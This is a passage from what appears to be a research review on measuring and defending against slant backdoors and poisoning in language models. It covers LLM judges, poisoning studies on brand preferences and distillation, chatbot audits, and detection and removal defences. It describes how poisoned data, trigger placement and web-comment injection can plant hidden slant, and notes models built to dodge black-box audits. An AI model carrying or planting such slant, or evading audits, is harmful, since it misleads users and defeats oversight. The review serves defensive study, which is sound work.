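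Errors matter most when the clean score is low. Let t be the true share of negative answers, h the chance that the judge recognises a negative answer, and f the chance that it wrongly calls another answer negative. Then:

reported share = t·h + (1 − t)·f

ChatGPT labelled none of the clean model's 200 answers about Biden negative. If its false-alarm rate f were above about 1.5%, the chance of that result would be less than 5%. With f = 1.5%, a reported share of 44.5% implies a true share of at least 43.7%, and more if the judge missed some negative answers. False alarms therefore cannot explain the result for Biden, unless the attack produced a kind of text that the judge misclassifies. For abortion, where the clean model's share was already 10%, the judge's errors could matter more.

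A judge needs checking for whether it agrees with people about which side of neutral a response falls on, as well as for how closely its scores correlate with theirs. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the median score of three human raters and the median score of three LLM judges had a correlation of 0.85 across 200 responses. The two medians were within one point of each other for 95.0% of responses, but on the same side of neutral for only 80.5%. The share of negative answers depends on that boundary, so it may be less reliable than the correlation suggests. Human raters also had difficulty with the boundary, and pairs of them agreed on the side only 75.9% of the time.

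A judge's errors can also favour one direction. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) asked models to label sentiment towards a topic, and several of the larger ones missed many positive cases on political subjects. A judge that made the same error would understate positive slant. The test had only 30 topics, which is too few to justify correcting scores, but the result is a good reason to check the judge on both positive and negative examples.

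A judge's scores may also overstate the size of a difference. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people's ratings of bias correlated with the judge's but covered a narrower range. If the same holds for negativity, a rise from 0.13 to 0.48 on the judge's scale would seem smaller to readers.

Repeating the test with the same judge does not remove these problems. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) ran GPT-5.4-mini twice on 200 responses and got the same stereotype label 94.0% of the time. The labels are therefore fairly stable, but the judge can still make the same error in both runs.

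A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people the researchers ask. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random. They seem to have valued different things from the experts. Propaganda is aimed at ordinary readers, so a judge that matches experts may predict its effect poorly.

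*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) raises the related objection that, on contested subjects such as hate speech and political affiliation, LLM judges tend to agree with one another more than people do, and replacing people with them can hide real disagreement. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights, for example, may disagree about whether an answer is slanted. A tester could recruit raters from both sides and report each side's scores separately.

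### Benchmarks that count mentions

Many tests of poisoned instruction-following models avoid the judge by counting names. The table arranges the main studies by what they count as success.

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced AutoPoison, the method Yan and colleagues used for their control with random requests. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used an AI agent to design the triggers and write the poisoned examples.

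| Study | When the behaviour should appear | What counts | How it is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* | On any request | The brand name appears | Text matching |
| Sun and colleagues | On one kind of task, such as writing a poem | The chosen name or type of word appears | Text matching |
| Li and colleagues | When the request contains "fast food" | The response names McDonald's | Text matching, then a GPT judge for unclear cases |
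| Baumgärtner and colleagues | On any request | The name appears with the chosen sentiment | PaLM 2 |
| Yan and colleagues | On one topic | The sentiment towards the topic has the chosen sign | ChatGPT |
| Das and colleagues | On one topic, with or without trigger words | Average negativity of the text | GPT-5-nano |

Counting names takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it measures exposure, not slant. AutoPoison's advertising attack was meant to promote McDonald's, but the paper's count treats a sample output as a success even though it mentions the view that McDonald's is "a terrible fast food chain", in reply to a question about unpopular opinions.

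Counts of how often a model mentions a name also need a baseline from a clean model. Li and colleagues report that poisoning 100 examples made a LLaMA-3.1 model name McDonald's in 88.95% of its responses to test requests with the trigger. Their results table has no row for a clean model, which would surely mention McDonald's fairly often when asked about fast food. With only ten poisoned examples, all five attacks they compared scored between 30% and 37% on a Qwen model. These similar scores might partly reflect how often the clean model names the chain anyway. The 88.95% figure also cannot come from a single run on all 50 test prompts, because each prompt is worth two percentage points.

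PoisonForge found that 11 of the 12 models exceeded a 70% success rate with ten poisoned examples among about 1,000, using the best of 16 attack configurations for each model. The average success rate over all configurations was 38.8%. The chosen name appeared in fewer than 0.5% of responses to other tasks on average, and scores on standard exams changed by about one point.

The kind of target word also affects the measurement. "Birds", one of the targets, is likely to appear in some poems without an attack, and the main results table does not give the clean models' rate on the poems. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that text matching can also miss real successes, because a search for "Guatemala" does not find "Guatemalan".

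Sun and colleagues found that the success rate for a single insertion of a fixed name fell from 33.7% to 11.4% when the requested text grew from 100 to 1,000 words, even though a longer text has more places for the name to appear. They think the name becomes too small a part of each training example. Putting the inserted item in the first fifth of the poisoned text raised success on long outputs from 13.2% to 45.6% when the item was a year and from 15.4% to 55.6% when it was a place. A test of slant should therefore include long answers and score their parts separately, in case the slant is confined to the opening.

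Two other benchmarks from 2024, BackdoorLLM and PoisonBench, also cover backdoors in language models. Sun and colleagues say both rely on explicit triggers, and Li and colleagues say the tasks in BackdoorLLM mostly call for short, fixed outputs such as refusals. Success on such tasks is easy to count, but it is weak evidence of whether a model can slant an essay.

An attack with a topic trigger can sometimes be measured without a judge. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) took the idea of a topic trigger from Virtual Prompt Injection and used artificial intelligence as the topic, but the model's task was to label the sentiment of short texts. The test used 300 texts about AI whose correct label was not "negative". Each text has a known correct label, so a tester can count wrong answers directly. The drawback is that the attack becomes a conventional backdoor again, causing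 wrong labels rather than slanted text.

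## Whether slant passes through poisoned data and reused models

A supply-chain attack succeeds only if the slant survives the victim's own training and reaches the model that people finally use.

### Three routes tested in 2021

In their December 2021 paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested three routes on XSum, with positive sentiment as the slant. For the first, they used a spun summariser to summarise training articles that contained the trigger. They kept the summaries that scored well on both sentiment and ROUGE-1, added them to the ordinary data and trained a clean model on the mixture. For the second, they spun a pretrained BART model on a different news collection, then fine-tuned it on clean XSum data. For the third, they fine-tuned a finished spun summariser on clean XSum data for 50,000 steps, about one pass through the training set.

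| What the attacker supplies | Positive, no trigger | Positive, trigger | Gain over clean model | Change in ROUGE-1, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spun summariser, used as it is | 40.3% | 65.3% | 24.1 points | −1.5 |
| Poisoned training data | 43.3% | 53.7% | 12.5 points | −1.1 |
| Spun pretrained model | 40.8% | 47.6% | 6.4 points | −3.6 |
| Spun summariser, fine-tuned on clean data | 41.0% | 44.8% | 3.6 points | −0.3 |

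In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's 2021 paper, the poisoned data passed on about half of the original gain, but it made up 28% of the final set (79,960 examples added to 204,045 ordinary ones). Most later studies of outside attackers poison 5% of the data or less, and the effect of Virtual Prompt Injection levelled off at about 1%. The 2021 paper reports no results for a smaller share, so its 12.5-point gain does not show what an outsider with a few hundred examples could achieve.

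The trigger accounts for 10.4 points of that gain, because even without it the poisoned model's summaries were 2.1 points more positive than the clean model's. Training on poisoned data has no equivalent of the loss term that rewards the opposite slant on ordinary articles, which may be why a little of the slant spread to articles without the trigger.

The spun pretrained model lost the most quality relative to the slant it passed on. In attacking it, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov scored slant only on the masked words that BART had to fill in. When they scored the whole output instead, the model soon degenerated into producing text that satisfied the classifier but failed at the main task.

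Clean fine-tuning removed about 85% of the finished summariser's gain. The victim used the same dataset as the attacker, so it is unclear how much slant would survive training on different articles. The remaining 3.6 points come from a single reported result, so a second training run might give a different figure.

### Brand preferences planted in pretraining

Developers collect most pretraining data from the web, where outsiders can add text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted preferences for Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers that favour the first name. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing.

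They pretrained models of five sizes from scratch, on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions. To score a model, they took each test question q, the answer a⁺ that favours the attacker's choice, and the same answer with the names swapped, a⁻:

preference score = share of test questions for which P(a⁺ | q) > P(a⁻ | q)

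Clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows the change in score from the clean model of the same size, averaged over the three pairs, when the poison was written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant.

| Parameters | Pretrained: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | Fine-tuned: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
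| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the highest dose had nearly the same effect on models of every size, while the lowest dose affected larger models more. Fine-tuning then removed most of the preference, especially from the larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift and the largest kept 14%.

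The remaining shift in the two largest models is too small to be sure of. The test has only 60 questions across the three pairs, so a shift of two or three points amounts to one or two answers changing sides. When the poisoned data had no speaker labels, the largest model ended 0.3 points below its clean baseline.

Fine-tuning may not explain the whole drop, because the test format changed too. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the same format as its poisoned data, but tested the fine-tuned models in a chat format. Testing the fine-tuned models in both formats would show how much of the preference remained.

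An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), found that such preferences can persist in larger models. The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters and poisoned 0.1% of their pretraining tokens. The poison favoured one side in 50 product comparisons, such as HP over Epson printers, and the wrong answer in 50 factual comparisons. After two stages of fine-tuning, the poisoned models still preferred the attacker's choices more often than clean models did.

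A bigger dose does not explain why the preference lasted. Zhang and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens in total, or at most 2 million per comparison, whereas the 1.3-billion-parameter model in the 2026 study was trained on about 52 million for a single pair. The two studies used different fine-tuning data, which may matter more. The persistence at a dose of 0.001% mentioned in the 2024 abstract is for a backdoor that produces gibberish. Zhang and colleagues did not test preferences below 0.1%.

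They do not class the planted preference as a backdoor, because it affects anyone who asks about the products. In practice, though, the two names work much like a topic trigger. Neither study's preference score covers questions about other brands, so the scores cannot show whether the slant is limited to the chosen names.

### From a web comment to a training set

Poison has an effect only if it survives the steps between a web page and a finished training set. Graf and colleagues estimated that chance for text posted in public comment sections:

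P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

For the first figure, they looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For the other two, they replaced comments in stored copies of pages, without posting anything on live sites, and ran the software that prepared Dolma 3, an openly documented training set.

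The result, 0.13%, is about twice Wikipedia's share of documents in Dolma 3. But an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that many documents. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, they would need to try about 190,000 pages (250/0.0013), which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

That target of 250 comes from a study of gibberish backdoors, in which the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and totalled 420,000. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain only about 12,500 tokens. The lowest dose that Graf and colleagues gave their largest model was about 520,000 tokens, equivalent to some 10,000 comments. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 8 million pages to place that many. The inclusion estimate and the training experiment therefore do not yet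 show that a modest commenting campaign could slant a model.

The 0.13% figure is uncertain. It may be too high, because a stored page does not show all of a site's protection against bots, and other developers may filter differently. But slanted opinions may be harder to remove than other poison. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a test of this step, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish but left about two-thirds of the brand claims.

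### What a likelihood preference measures

A preference score compares two answers that the tester supplies. If a model gives "Citroen is more reliable than Renault" a probability of 0.0002 and the reverse claim 0.0001, the score shows a preference for Citroen, even though the model would write that sentence only about twice in 10,000 answers. It might usually say that both brands are reliable.

The score needs no LLM judge and works on small models that cannot write a coherent comparison. A higher score than the clean model's shows that the poison changed the model's probabilities, but not how often a user would read a slanted answer or how slanted it would be.

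Training on false statements can change a model's preferences much more than its behaviour. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models on false statements, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, with 1,000 statements for each false claim. The models gave the false capital a higher probability in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. The paper then used the models' answers to seven yes-or-no questions to pick a capital from eight cards. This method picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

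The game causes part of this gap, since its fixed rule corrects any single wrong answer. But the gap also appears on single questions that separate the true capital from the false one. On these, the smallest poisoned model favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for clean models.

A preference score can also miss a real change if it records only which answer is more likely. At half the dose, the smallest model still gave the true capital the higher probability for some facts, but the average gap on these facts had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token.

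Checking written answers takes more work but comes closer to measuring what readers see. Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on misleading Facebook posts about arson in Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings. Two people labelled the answers without knowing which training the model had received. The claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared as fact in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Across training runs on the misleading posts, the count ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers. A similar test with open questions about Citroen or HP would show whether the planted preferences reach users.

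### Number or share of poisoned examples

Attackers can control how many poisoned examples they plant, but usually not how much clean data surrounds them. Larger training sets protect a model if the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned examples.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* is the main evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training data. The researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more data. Adding 250 poisoned documents planted a gibberish backdoor at every size, though these documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. Adding 100 did not work. The researchers found a similar pattern for a backdoor that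 switches from English to German. They also found it for one that makes a model comply with harmful requests, which they tested with 1,000 to 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples.

None of those results concerns slant, and the paper leaves open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. The brand-preference experiment allows a rough check, because larger models were trained on more poisoned tokens at the same poisoned share of the data. The next table pairs pretrained models that were trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens but at shares that differ tenfold.

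| Poisoned tokens | Higher share | Lower share |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65 million parameters, 0.01%: +9.5 | 709 million, 0.001%: +11.1 |
| About 0.6 million | 150 million parameters, 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001%: +11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million parameters, 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million, 0.01%: +17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million parameters, 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01%: +18.7 |

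The effects are within two points of each other in three of the four rows, which suggests that the number matters more. This is weak evidence, because the models also differ in size and the effect in the last two rows is close to the highest level seen at any dose. The pattern is less clear after fine-tuning.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Phantom Transfer* for positive sentiment towards a chosen entity. The sentiment passed from a teacher model to its students and depended on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of examples.

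The kind of clean data also matters. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird and gets a name long out of use. Afterwards, at most 10.0% of replies to Michael on other subjects sounded as if they came from the 19th century. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users got modern bird names, the figure for Qwen3-8B rose to 71.9% for Michael but stayed low for other users, even though the poisoned share of the data had fallen from 100% to about 3%.

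Clarke and colleagues suggest that the added examples provide a contrast. If every example contains both Michael and a bird question, the data don't show which one calls for the old-fashioned answer. The experiment concerns a persona, not slant, but the same reasoning could apply to a slant tied to a name.

Clean examples that contain the trigger can have the reverse effect, as the unslanted examples about Joe Biden did in the Virtual Prompt Injection study. A poisoning rate does not distinguish these from clean examples without the trigger. Studies of slant should therefore report how many examples are poisoned, how many are clean with the trigger, and how many are clean without it.

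### From teacher to student

Developers often build a small model by distillation, which trains a "student" on the answers of a larger "teacher". Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, tested whether the student picks up the teacher's slant along with its skills. They put 25 poisoned examples among the 10,000 (0.25%) used to fine-tune a 9-billion-parameter teacher. These examples made its summaries of product reviews advertise an invented company, Gibble. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter student on the teacher's answers to 5,000 other requests.

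A second attack used 50 poisoned examples (0.5%) from a range of tasks. The table gives the share of outputs that contained the advert, averaged over three runs. Clean models never produced the advert.

| Attack | Tested on | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review summaries only | Review summaries | 69.4% (± 9.8) | 76.9% (± 7.2) |
| Review summaries only | Other tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Many tasks | Tasks used in distillation | 69.2% (± 5.2) | 73.6% (± 4.0) |
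| Many tasks | Unseen tasks | 5.6% (± 2.8) | 33.4% (± 6.1) |

The paper says the student amplifies the bias. The evidence does not support that for review summaries, where the 7.5-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points if the ± figures are standard deviations. But on unseen tasks, the student's increase is far larger than the variation between runs.

That increase may be due to the larger share of adverts in the student's training data. Poison made up 0.5% of the teacher's training data, but if the teacher added the advert as often during distillation as in the test, about 69% of the student's training answers contained it. A student trained on so many adverts could easily learn to add them everywhere.

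This slant depends on the task, not on a name in the input. Chaudhari and colleagues measured success by looking for the word "Gibble" and used a second model to remove false positives, so their figures measure exposure rather than slant.

In another test, backdoors with rare triggers mostly failed to pass from teacher models to students. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled each of six backdoored models into a clean one using ordinary requests. The backdoors made the teachers comply with 10.3% to 93.3% of harmful requests, but the students complied with less than 6%. For the backdoor triggered by mentions of OpenAI, the success rate fell from 19.3% in the teacher to 5.0% in the student, compared with 2.0% when the trigger was absent.

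The backdoors probably failed to pass to the student models because the triggers hardly ever occurred in the distillation requests, so the students never saw the behaviour. De Muri and colleagues also built backdoors that did survive distillation, so these failures don't guarantee safety. The researchers measured harmful answers and answers in French, not slant.

Whether a spun model passes its slant to a student may depend largely on how common the targeted name is. If one request in 10,000 mentions the name, a training set the size of Alpaca's, with 52,000 requests, would contain about five slanted answers. A famous company would appear far more often. To test this directly, researchers could distil models spun on common and rare names, then measure the slant in each student.

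### Deployed systems

None of the works named so far documents a public system deliberately trained to slant its output when a trigger appears. The favouritism that Finke and Casper found in some companies' models may be unintended.

Audits of chatbots can look like evidence of a trained slant. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. It counted 128 answers from each model about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true.

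Claude and Mistral both searched the web before answering, so their claims could have come from pages they had just retrieved. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude quoted a Russian state media report and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence to stating the claim as fact. Amazon's assistant Alexa had a similar problem in 2020, when it gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading websites.

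GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. The block reduced the number of answers whose searches returned any of those sites from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, going from 10 to 13. This does not show that the claims came from training, because other pages may repeat them and 34 answers are too few to reveal a modest difference.

An auditor looking for a trained slant would have to switch off web search and compare the model's answers about different names with a clean model's. Showing that someone planted the slant on purpose would take further evidence, such as the training data or the developer's records.

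## Measuring whether slant can be detected or removed

Researchers designed most early backdoor defences for image classifiers. These defences assume that each input has one correct label, which a tester can easily check, and that the trigger changes that label. This does not hold for spin, since an article has many acceptable summaries. The tester may also not know whether the attacker wanted praise, insults or something else. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore looked instead for a name that changes the model's output much more than other names do, which would suggest tampering.

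### The outlier test

Their test only requires sending text to the model and reading the output, so a social media platform could run it on a news-summarising bot without seeing the model's weights. The tester needs a list of candidate triggers, such as the names of people and organisations, and follows these steps:

1. Insert one candidate name into every article in a test set.
2. Run the model on the original and the altered articles.
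3. Convert each output into an embedding with a separate model that gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings.
4. Measure the distance between the two embeddings for each article, and average it over the whole test set.
5. Repeat this for every name on the list, and look for names with an unusually large average.

The last step uses an anomaly index:

anomaly index = (x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD)

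Here x is the average change for one name, and M is the median of these averages across all names. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the averages from M. The factor 1.4826 makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The test flags any name whose index is above 2.24 and marks the model as spun if it flags at least one name.

Suppose that five names change the output by 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.25. The median is 0.10, and the distances from it are 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.02 and 0.15, so the MAD is 0.02. The last name scores:

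(0.25 − 0.10) / (1.4826 × 0.02) ≈ 5.1

The test flags the outlier. A test based on the mean and standard deviation would miss it, because the outlier raises the mean to 0.128 and the standard deviation to 0.070, which reduces its score to about 1.7.

The test needs no clean model because the other names serve as the baseline. This works only if most of the names are not triggers. If an attacker spun the model on more than half of them, the median would shift and possibly no name would stand out.

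### Results and false alarms

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the test on three summarisers, each spun for a different meta-task with the trigger "Twitter". The list contained 40 Fortune 500 company names, all single tokens in BART's vocabulary. The test correctly flagged "Twitter" and marked the models as spun. "Facebook" also had a high index, probably because its meaning is similar. A tester given both names would still have to score the outputs for sentiment, toxicity and so on to find out what the attacker wanted.

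"Twitter" was a fairly easy case. With positive spin, sentiment rose by 28.3 points for this trigger, a large gain, but by less than 12 points for seven of the fifteen triggers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov do not report whether the test would catch those weaker attacks. They expect that training a model to evade the test would also weaken its slant.

They give no false-alarm rate for clean models, but the threshold allows a rough estimate. They describe 2.24 as corresponding to a 97.5% probability that the name is an outlier. In fact, it means that 97.5% of ordinary values in a normal distribution lie within 2.24 standard deviations of the centre. Half of the remaining 2.5% are unusually high, so each harmless name has a 1.25% chance of being flagged. For 40 independent names:

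P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − 0.9875⁴⁰ ≈ 40%

A list of 1,000 names would produce about 12 false alarms. Raising the threshold to about 3.2 would reduce the chance of any false alarm among 40 names to 2.5% and still flag the name in the example above. Real changes may not follow a normal distribution, so the best check would be to run the test on several clean models.

Computing time also limits how long the list can be. Checking 40 names on XSum's roughly 11,300 test articles requires about 465,000 summaries, including those of the original articles. A tester could save time by screening a long list on a few hundred articles and using the full set only for the most suspicious names.

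### Searching a whole vocabulary

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) searched for triggers on a much larger scale. They trained about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, along with matching clean models. Some of the backdoored models give extremely negative answers in response to a trigger such as "pls". Others criticise Elon Musk whenever the request concerns him.

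The search requires the tester to know what kind of behaviour to look for. It inserts each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 requests and ranks the tokens by how often they produce that behaviour. This takes some 3.6 million responses per model. Across all types of attack, including those unrelated to sentiment, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

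The search was easier than it would be in practice because Hughes and colleagues always included the planted trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A high rank is also not always evidence that the search has found the trigger. In one model trained to label harmful requests as safe, the planted trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens produced the attacker's label too.

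The attack on Musk is the closest to spin, and it worked on all six base models. Between 55% and 100% of answers that discussed Musk were negative, compared with at most 3% when the request did not concern him. Hughes and colleagues think a token search would miss this attack, as would anyone who does not already suspect the target. A random sample of tokens probably would not include Musk's name, though a list of public figures might.

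They also noticed a possible warning sign. Models trained for negative sentiment scored up to 10% higher than their clean counterparts on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, while scores on three other standard tests changed by about 2.5% or less. But spotting such a shift requires a matching clean model, which Hughes and colleagues assume the tester does not have.

### Comparing a model with its peers

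The audit by Min and colleagues needs no trigger words, but the tester still has to choose the topics. The model answers each prompt six times, and GPT-4o-mini groups the answers that have the same meaning. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy is zero when all six answers mean the same thing. The audit converts it into a confidence score from 0 to 100, where 100 means zero entropy, and combines this with a score for how much the model's main answer differs from those of other models:

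suspicion = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × divergence

A model that gives six equivalent answers and has a divergence of 75 scores 40 + 45 = 85, which is the threshold for reporting a case.

To test the audit, Min and colleagues trained four models on 100 negative answers about one public figure and 100 answers about other subjects. After training, 73% to 88% of the models' answers about that person were negative. The audit flagged every relevant prompt for two models, 83.3% for the third and 71.4% for the fourth. The lower rates equal 5/6 and 5/7, so the test may have used very few prompts. The flagged prompts' average suspicion scores, 86.5 to 91.7, are uninformative because a prompt had to score about 85 to be flagged.

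The audit also found unusual answers on nine of 12 topics in five models that nobody had tampered with for the experiment. In one case, the ordinary Llama-3.1 model was consistently negative about the same public figure. The share of flagged prompts may therefore be more useful than a single flag. For Llama-3.1, that share was 71.4% after the negative training. The published list of high-scoring cases for the ordinary model includes only one of the 30 prompts about this person.

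However, a model with an attacker's slant may not give uniform answers. Six answers that criticise a politician for six different failings would all be negative but differ in meaning, so the entropy would be high and the audit would miss the slant. Grouping answers by their attitude to the politician, rather than by their full meaning, would avoid this problem.

### Filtering the training data

A developer who has the training data can look for the attack there instead. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied models that encourage harmful acts in a politician's favour. They found that auditors using fixed sets of questions detected nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about, but checking the training data turned up poisoned examples.

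*Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* tests a filter that screens training data for accuracy rather than slant. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every response in the training set from 0 to 5 and kept only the highly rated examples. They expected poisoned examples to score badly because the slanted answers respond to an extra instruction that was later removed from the request.

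The filter reduced the training set from 52,002 examples to between 9,100 and 9,300. The table below shows how many of the 520 poisoned examples in each attack remained, estimated from the published poisoning rates. GPT-4 rated the quality of the model's answers on the topic out of 10, and the last column shows how much the attack had lowered that rating.

| Attack | Poisoning rate after filtering | Poisoned examples left | Drop in answer quality without filtering |
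|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, negative | 0.03% | 3 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI, positive | 0.13% | 12 | 1.0 |
| Joe Biden, negative | 0.15% | 14 | 2.0 |
| Abortion, negative | 0.70% | 64 | 1.0 |
| Abortion, positive | 0.90% | 83 | 0.7 |
| Joe Biden, positive | 1.14% | 106 | 0.7 |

The poisoning rate was 1% in every case before filtering. For positive slant about Biden, the filter kept about 20% of the poisoned examples and 18% of the ordinary ones, so the poisoning rate rose. The attack still became weaker, possibly because the number of poisoned examples fell from 520 to about 106.

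Yan and colleagues count the filter as successful against both attacks on OpenAI and the negative attack on Biden. It only partly reduced the slant in the other three. The filter was least effective against the attacks that had harmed answer quality least, which suggests that it catches crude slant better than subtle slant. An attacker with a better writing model might therefore get more examples past it.

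Yan and colleagues also tried adding to each user's instruction a request for accurate, unbiased answers. This had almost no effect on slant in Alpaca. In a poisoned version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, it reduced the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%. Adding unslanted examples on the targeted topic worked better, but a developer cannot cover every topic an attacker might choose.

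### Removing slant from a finished model

Das and colleagues also tested whether a user could remove the backdoors they had planted. They used two measures, and a high value on either favours the attacker. Resistance is how much of the slant remains after the defence. Costliness is how much general ability the model loses in the process, measured by its MMLU score.

They tested two defences, CROW and CleanGen. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activations change more consistently from one layer to the next, because earlier work had found that these changes were irregular when the input contained a trigger. CleanGen leaves the suspect model unchanged and runs a second, trusted model beside it. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces that token with one from the trusted model.

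The table shows results for negative attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, averaged over three topics and four poisoning rates. The clean model scores 0.13 for negativity and 46% on MMLU.

| Attack | Negativity: no defence | CROW | CleanGen | MMLU: no defence | CROW | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Backdoor Attack | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 44% | 40% | 46% |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 43% | 38% | 45% |
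| Virtual Prompt Injection | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 46% | 40% | 46% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 43% | 32% | 47% |
| DPO | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 36% | 29% | 46% |

(The paper prints an average MMLU score of 24% for plain fine-tuning and DPO after CleanGen, but every individual result is between 44% and 47%. The table uses the average of those results.)

CROW did not remove the strongest attack, Virtual Prompt Injection. It reduced average negativity from 0.40 to 0.33 when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but increased it from 0.39 to 0.46 when all of the data was poisoned. A defence tested only at low poisoning rates could therefore look more effective than it would be against a malicious model builder.

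CROW also lowered MMLU scores in every row. Costliness compares the defended model with the clean one, so it includes any damage done by the attack. The DPO models ended 17 points below the clean model, but they had lost 10 of those points before the defence. CROW itself lowered the score by 7 points for the DPO models and 11 for the plain fine-tuned models. Applying CROW to the clean model would show how much ability it removes when there is no backdoor.

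CleanGen brought every attack close to the clean score with almost no loss of ability. Its main drawback, according to Das and colleagues, is that it keeps two models in memory. The test was also unusually favourable, because the trusted model was the same Llama-2 model that they had backdoored. A user with that clean copy could use it instead of the suspect model. One badly damaged DPO model scored 21% on MMLU without the defence and 47% with it, which suggests that many of the answers came from the trusted model. A fairer test would use a trusted model from a different family, or a smaller one.

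### Over-correction

When the attack had aimed for positive slant, CROW sometimes left the model more negative than the clean one, which Das and colleagues call over-correction. For the Composite Backdoor Attack, CROW raised average negativity from 0.11 to 0.14, slightly above the clean model's 0.13. The average rose more on abortion, from about 0.13 to 0.18.

They describe the result as effectively inserting a negative backdoor, but the evidence for that is weak. A backdoor's effect depends on its trigger, and the published scores do not show whether the extra negativity depends on one. Their other example is DPO, which rose from 0.15 to 0.19. Those models were already more negative than the clean one before the defence, so CROW had no positive slant to over-correct. Scores for a clean model treated with CROW would show whether the defence makes answers more negative in general.

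### Pruning

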